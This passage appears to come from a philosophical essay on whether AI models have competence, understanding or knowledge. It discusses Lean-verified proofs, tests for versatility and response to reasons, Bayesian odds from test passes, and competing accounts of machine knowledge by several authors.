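The schoolbook method is an excellent reason to believe that 36 + 59 is 95, even though the model did not use it. The response that deferred to the professor was faithful, but it gave a poor reason for a wrong answer. Users need a faithful explanation to predict how a system will handle other questions, but a sound justification is enough if they only want to know whether to believe a particular answer. They can often check a justification without knowing where it came from.

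Mathematics provides the clearest example. Lean is a programming language in which people write proofs that a computer can check. A small program at its core accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps. An author who leaves a gap must mark it with the word "sorry". A complete proof justifies the theorem whether it came from a mathematician, a language model or a random search.

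Without such a check, readers have to rely on experts. In February 2026, OpenAI published *Our First Proof submissions*, a model's attempts at ten research problems, and acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In August it announced that Astra had solved ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that the company published Lean versions of all ten proofs, none of which contained "sorry". According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the mathematical arguments, and people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions.

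Suppose a company publishes a hundred theorems from a model but supplies complete Lean proofs for only sixty. Until experts have reviewed the other forty, a reader has much better grounds to believe the sixty.

A complete Lean proof establishes that a formal statement is true given its definitions, but not that the statement means what its author says it means. For example, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and (2 − 3) + 3 is 3. A proof of this is correct, but a reader who took the minus sign in its usual sense would draw a false conclusion. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, because the statement is much shorter.

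A sound proof also doesn't show how far the model that wrote it responds to mathematical reasons. A program that strung symbols together at random until Lean accepted the result would produce a valid proof without responding to any reasons. Random search is far too unlikely to find long proofs of hard theorems to explain Astra's results, but a model might still rely partly on familiar patterns of argument without registering why they work. A tester could remove one of a theorem's assumptions and ask the model to try again. If the model responds to reasons, it should notice which steps no longer follow and then repair them or report that it can't.

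## Whether the three marks together identify competence

A tester who removes an assumption from a theorem and asks a model to prove it again is checking two marks at once. The model has to respond to a change in the reasons, and it has to use what it knows on a new task. Any single test can mislead, but tests for all three marks might together tell competence from narrow skill. The argument for this hope runs as follows:

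1. Genuine competence is stable, and it transfers to changed circumstances and related tasks.
2. Such competence is the best explanation of versatility, performance-transcendence and rational justification.
3. Testers can check for each of these marks.
4. So tests for the three marks separate competence from narrow skill.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, since competence is whatever explains a success and would also produce success in changed circumstances. Competence is "stable" in the sense that it doesn't depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as the scratch on Ben's oven dial. A stroke can still destroy a competence overnight, and a network can lose one when its developers train it on something else.

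Whether premise 2 is true depends on what else could explain the marks. A model can produce good explanations by imitation, and broad transfer can come from something more like a mood than knowledge, as may have happened in the models trained on insecure code.

Performance-transcendence fits premise 2 worst. Ben keeps his narrow skill while he sleeps, just as Anna keeps her competence. A finite record doesn't determine what Ben has learned either, since nobody could discover the radio programme by counting his good loaves. Both halves of the mark are true of almost any disposition, so they don't distinguish competence, though they do explain why testers have to look beyond the record.

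Premise 3 is true if the tests only have to show how a person or system responds. Testers can change one fact and look for effects of the change elsewhere, remove an obstacle they named beforehand, or compare verdicts on two sets of case notes. These tests would not reveal whether a system is aware of anything.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the tests separate competence from narrow skill only if narrow systems seldom pass them. Similarly, rain is the best explanation of a wet street, but a wet street is a good sign of rain only in towns where nobody washes the streets.

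### Cases where the marks come apart

In the table below, "yes" under performance-transcendence means that something that produces the successes also covers cases outside the record. Anything versatile or responsive to reasons also has this mark, so only five of the eight possible combinations can occur. One of the five needs two cases.

| Case | Versatility | Performance-transcendence | Response to good reasons | What explains the success |
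|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who taps the loaf | yes | yes | yes | competence |
| Edmund, whose friend invented a warning about thin ice and happened to be right | yes | yes | yes | luck |
| A spreadsheet that recalculates a household budget | yes | yes | no | its formulas |
| Nurses who recognise an infection but cannot yet say how | little | yes | yes | competence |
| Ben, who bakes by the radio | no | yes | no | narrow skill |
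| Block's look-up machine | no | no | no | stored replies |

Edmund's case shows that the marks are not sufficient, since he is right only by chance. He may well be competent at judging whom to trust, but that doesn't explain why he is right about the ice, just as an archer's skill doesn't explain a hit that is due to a second gust of wind.

The nurses show that competence doesn't require much versatility. They could use the signs of infection at the bedside but could not yet teach them to anyone. The chicken-sexer is like the nurses if he responds to a smell or a shape that he hasn't noticed, and like Ben if his success depends on some accident of the hatchery.

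The spreadsheet is a harder case. Its formulas explain why the totals are right and would keep them right if the rent went up, so by the working definition it is competent at adding up a budget. But hardly anyone would say that it knows what the household spends. The spreadsheet does not respond to reasons, so doing so is not necessary for competence, though it may be necessary for knowledge.

### How much a pass is worth

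If the marks are neither necessary nor sufficient, they can still be evidence, and the strength of the evidence depends on two pass rates:

new odds = old odds × (share of competent systems that pass ÷ share of narrow systems that pass)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of competent systems and 30% of narrow ones pass each test. A pass then triples the odds that a system is competent. If a tester starts at even odds, one pass raises the probability of competence to 75%. Three independent passes raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

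"Independent" means that, among narrow systems, those that pass one test are no more likely than the others to pass the next, and likewise among competent systems. Developers can easily break this condition. Suppose that 30% of narrow systems have had training on material that resembles all three tests, and that they pass everything, while the other narrow systems pass nothing. Each test still has a pass rate of 30% among narrow systems, but the odds are now very different:

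| Tests passed | Odds of competence if the tests are independent | Odds if the same training gets narrow systems through all three |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Two | 9 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Three | 27 to 1 | about 2.4 to 1 |

The odds in the last column fall slightly because competent systems sometimes fail a test by accident. Only about 73% of them pass all three, while the specially trained narrow systems always do. Less extreme assumptions give a similar result. If 20% of narrow systems have had the special training and the rest pass each test one time in eight, the odds after three passes are about 3.6 to 1, hardly better than after one pass.

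This can happen when test questions are contaminated, or when a tester writes all three tests in the same style or draws them from the same textbook. Even when everyone is honest, a separate test for performance-transcendence adds little, because anything versatile or responsive to reasons already has something underlying its performance record.

The starting odds also matter. A buyer who thinks only one in ten of the systems on offer is competent starts with odds of 1 to 9, and three independent passes raise them only to 3 to 1. Failures can be more informative than passes. With the same invented figures, 10% of competent systems and 70% of narrow ones fail a test, so one failure divides the odds by 7, unless something incidental, such as a confusing prompt, caused the failure.

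The pass rates have to come from systems like the one being tested. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, gives the example of a bar exam. A high score is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because students who do well have usually had relevant experience and can apply what they learned. A language model can get the same score without that experience, and perhaps without being able to apply the law to unfamiliar cases. The results on potemkin understanding, where models defined concepts they could not use, suggest this worry is realistic.

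### Two ways to predict how far something falls

The odds calculation assumes that passing a test is evidence of something else. Some people think that the success is itself the understanding. Chen and colleagues explain the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measured distances for certain times. EQUATION uses the formula

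distance = ½ × g × time²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, which the measurements include, so on one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%.

Two imaginary scientists agree on all these facts. Dr Benchmark thinks that performance is at least part of understanding, and so concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode thinks that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because its structure captures how distance depends on time. Someone who agrees with Dr Benchmark about performance can still prefer EQUATION if the test includes new cases. For example, if LOOK-UP's table lists only whole seconds, it has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres.

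Chen and colleagues recommend replacing "Does it understand?" with "Does S understand T?", and saying exactly what S and T are, rather than choosing between the scientists. S might be a model alone, a model with internet access, or a model together with the person who prompts it. T might be falling objects in general or only small ones in a vacuum. One then has to say whether understanding consists in S's internal structure or in what S can do, and whether S also needs the right history or some kind of experience. The answer can be a matter of degree. If understanding consists in internal structure, a system with Newton's laws understands planets more deeply than one with only Kepler's, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. If it consists in ability, the system that succeeds at more tasks understands more deeply.

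One could also drop the question of understanding and only measure success under stated conditions. One reason to do so, which Chen and colleagues mention, is that performance may matter most when an AI system is a tool. One could then report only that LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time for the listed intervals in ordinary air. This avoids a lot of fruitless argument, and it is enough for a buyer who will only need those intervals. If she may need others, she has to find out how the program gets its answers.

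The proposal in Miracchi's (2019) *A Competence Framework for Artificial Intelligence Research* would give her a way to organise that search. Miracchi is interested in building an artificial agent that has a mind in the sense that people and animals do, and divides the explanation among three models. An agent model describes the intelligent behaviour without trying to reduce it to mechanisms. A basis model describes the system in computational, mechanical or behavioural terms. A generative model explains how changes in the basis make a difference to the agent. Miracchi uses competence in the agent model to clarify what researchers mean by robustness, flexibility and autonomy.

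The small network that learned to add on a circle illustrates the three models, although nobody thinks it has a mind. The agent model would describe it as adding, the basis model would list its weights and frequencies, and the generative model would include the fact that its accuracy falls to chance without five of those frequencies. On this approach, a test score helps to describe a system's competence, but researchers need the other two models to explain why the system has it and when it would lose it.

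### Kinds of knowledge for machines

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul keep the word "knowledge" but distinguish two kinds, instrumental and worldly. On their account, a system has instrumental knowledge of a truth because of what it can do, such as giving relevant and mostly correct answers to a wide range of questions. Worldly knowledge also requires the system to grasp the truth by using a world model, a representation that preserves the causal structure of real things and processes. For example, a person knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball because she has some idea of how objects move when forces act on them.

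They put this question to GPT-4 ten times in 2023, and it always gave the right answer. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it gave the opposite answer eight times out of ten. The model may have compared how plausible the two phrases sounded, which would work better for common phrases than for rare ones. A very mild rewording was enough to make it fail a test of versatility. One question put to a 2023 model is little evidence about the models of late 2026, but it illustrates what Yildirim and Paul mean by instrumental knowledge with little worldly knowledge.

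They think language models may have some worldly knowledge. Predicting text well may lead a network to recover part of the process that produced the text, as a network trained on Othello moves came to represent the board. But detailed world models take a lot of computation, and a rough one is often good enough. They therefore expect a language model to have as much worldly knowledge as its common tasks require, and to do worse when a question needs finer detail.

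Some critics think this already concedes too much. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Goddu and colleagues call it "misguided and downright dangerous" to credit AI systems with even part of human-like knowledge, because people will then misjudge the technology's limits. In their view, current language models have no genuine beliefs and generate language without grasping meaning or truth.

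*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) instead distinguishes reliability from reflection. On this account, reflective knowledge requires people to understand why a claim counts as true or, failing that, to keep checking how reliable their sources are. Language models nearly meet the reliabilist's standard, but they pass on information whose reflective basis people had already established. In Sosa's terms, they might have something like animal knowledge but not reflective knowledge, although Hila reserves "knowledge" for the reflective kind. Hila mainly worries that people who rely on models for correct answers will stop trying to understand those answers.

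The claim that people established the basis in advance describes the models of 2024 better than those of 2026. OpenAI credits Astra with the mathematical arguments for ten problems that nobody had solved before. Hila could reply that the proofs became knowledge only once people or a proof checker had examined them. That seems too strict, since a mathematician can know a theorem before the referees have read her proof.

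The strictest view is that attributing knowledge to a language model is a category mistake. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, start from the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. They argue that models have no beliefs, because belief is a mental state and machines have no mental states. They argue that models also have no justification, because an account of how a model arrived at an answer is not a reason to believe the answer. Their third argument is that models follow patterns in text instead of checking claims against the world. Krzanowski and Lipińska call what models do have "knowledgeS", for simulated knowledge, and are unsure whether it is a new kind of knowledge or only gives people a false sense of meaning.

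Krzanowski and Lipińska also allow that future AI systems might meet the traditional standard. This is hard to reconcile with the charge of a category mistake. If attributing knowledge to a machine were a category mistake, like attributing weight to a number, better engineering could not make it correct. If a future machine could have knowledge, then today's machines lack something that a machine can have, and researchers can reasonably ask what it is and how to test for it.

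### A survey and a platypus

These writers' disagreements reflect a wider division of opinion. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, received answers to a short survey from 105 people, of whom about half identified themselves as philosophers and 36% as computer scientists. Two of the questions were whether large language models have knowledge now and whether they could have it in theory:

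| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do they know now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they know in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The rest were undecided, found the question unclear or gave some other answer. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, and 11% of the philosophers is only about six people, so the figures are a rough guide to opinion in either field. They also date from 2024, and newer models may have changed some people's minds about the first question, though they have less bearing on the second.

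Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists said that non-human entities cannot have knowledge, so most of the philosophers who said the same about language models must have had another reason.

Fierro and colleagues suspect that computer scientists and philosophers partly mean different things by "knowledge". In the survey, 52% of the computer scientists agreed that knowledge is simply true belief, while 49% of the philosophers disagreed. But the groups were much closer on other definitions. About six in ten people in each group accepted that knowledge is what someone reaches through intellectual virtue, which roughly means by aiming at the truth and succeeding for that reason. Different definitions can therefore explain only part of the gap.

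The researchers show how much the definition of knowledge can matter by asking a small model, Llama-3-8B, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do lay eggs. When asked to explain step by step why platypuses are mammals, it correctly cited fur and milk, and its explanation included the fact that platypuses are unusual in laying eggs. The model knows that platypuses are mammals if knowledge is true belief with a good justification, or true belief that mostly leads to correct predictions, but not if knowledge requires a belief that is consistent with everything else the model believes.

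The strict verdict seems unfair. A zookeeper might also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning they generally don't, and nobody would conclude she is ignorant about platypuses. A better test would ask whether all mammals give birth to live young. If the model said yes without noticing the conflict, that would be a real failure to combine two pieces of information.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about a word

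The three verdicts on Llama-3 rest on the same answers, so they differ only about what "knowledge" means. One way to recognise such a dispute is to check whether both sides predict the same result for a test that nobody has run. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode would both predict that LOOK-UP fails at 2.5 seconds, because they agree about how the programs work and disagree only about what "understanding" means.

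Much of Yildirim and Paul's disagreement with Krzanowski and Lipińska is about terminology. Both pairs accept that models give many correct answers but deny that this alone amounts to ordinary human knowledge. Yildirim and Paul call what the models do have instrumental knowledge, while Krzanowski and Lipińska call it knowledgeS. Hila and a follower of Sosa could likewise agree that a model is reliable and unreflective, and differ only about whether to call that a lesser kind of knowledge.

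Yildirim and Paul think that a model's answers may draw on a partial representation of the world, whereas Krzanowski and Lipińska think that they reflect only correlations in text. These views lead to different predictions about the effects of altering a network's internal activity. The map that Beckmann and colleagues found in the random-walk taxi network counts against the idea that predicting sequences can produce only correlations, though it doesn't show how much of the world a large language model represents.

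Whether models have mental states is also a factual question, at least for anyone who thinks such states are more than patterns of behaviour. The three tests don't help settle it. A system with no experience of any kind could, as far as anyone can tell, pass them all, and Chomsky's patient would fail most of them until her injury healed.

Goddu and colleagues' warning also raises the factual question of how people react to the word "knowledge". Researchers could tell one group of users that a model has "instrumental knowledge" of medicine and another that it often answers medical questions correctly, then compare how readily each group accepts the model's mistakes. If the first group accepted more of them, that would be a good reason to avoid the phrase, even if Yildirim and Paul's definition is clear.

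A dispute about a word can also matter in practice when a rule contains that word. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, through many conversations. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in the same state, but it has never met her. People may want to say that the system understands Alex but not Alex B., although it would respond to both in the same way. If a clinic's rules require a therapist to "understand the patient", its managers have to decide whether that means having a history with her or being able to help her, and they can't settle this by testing the system.
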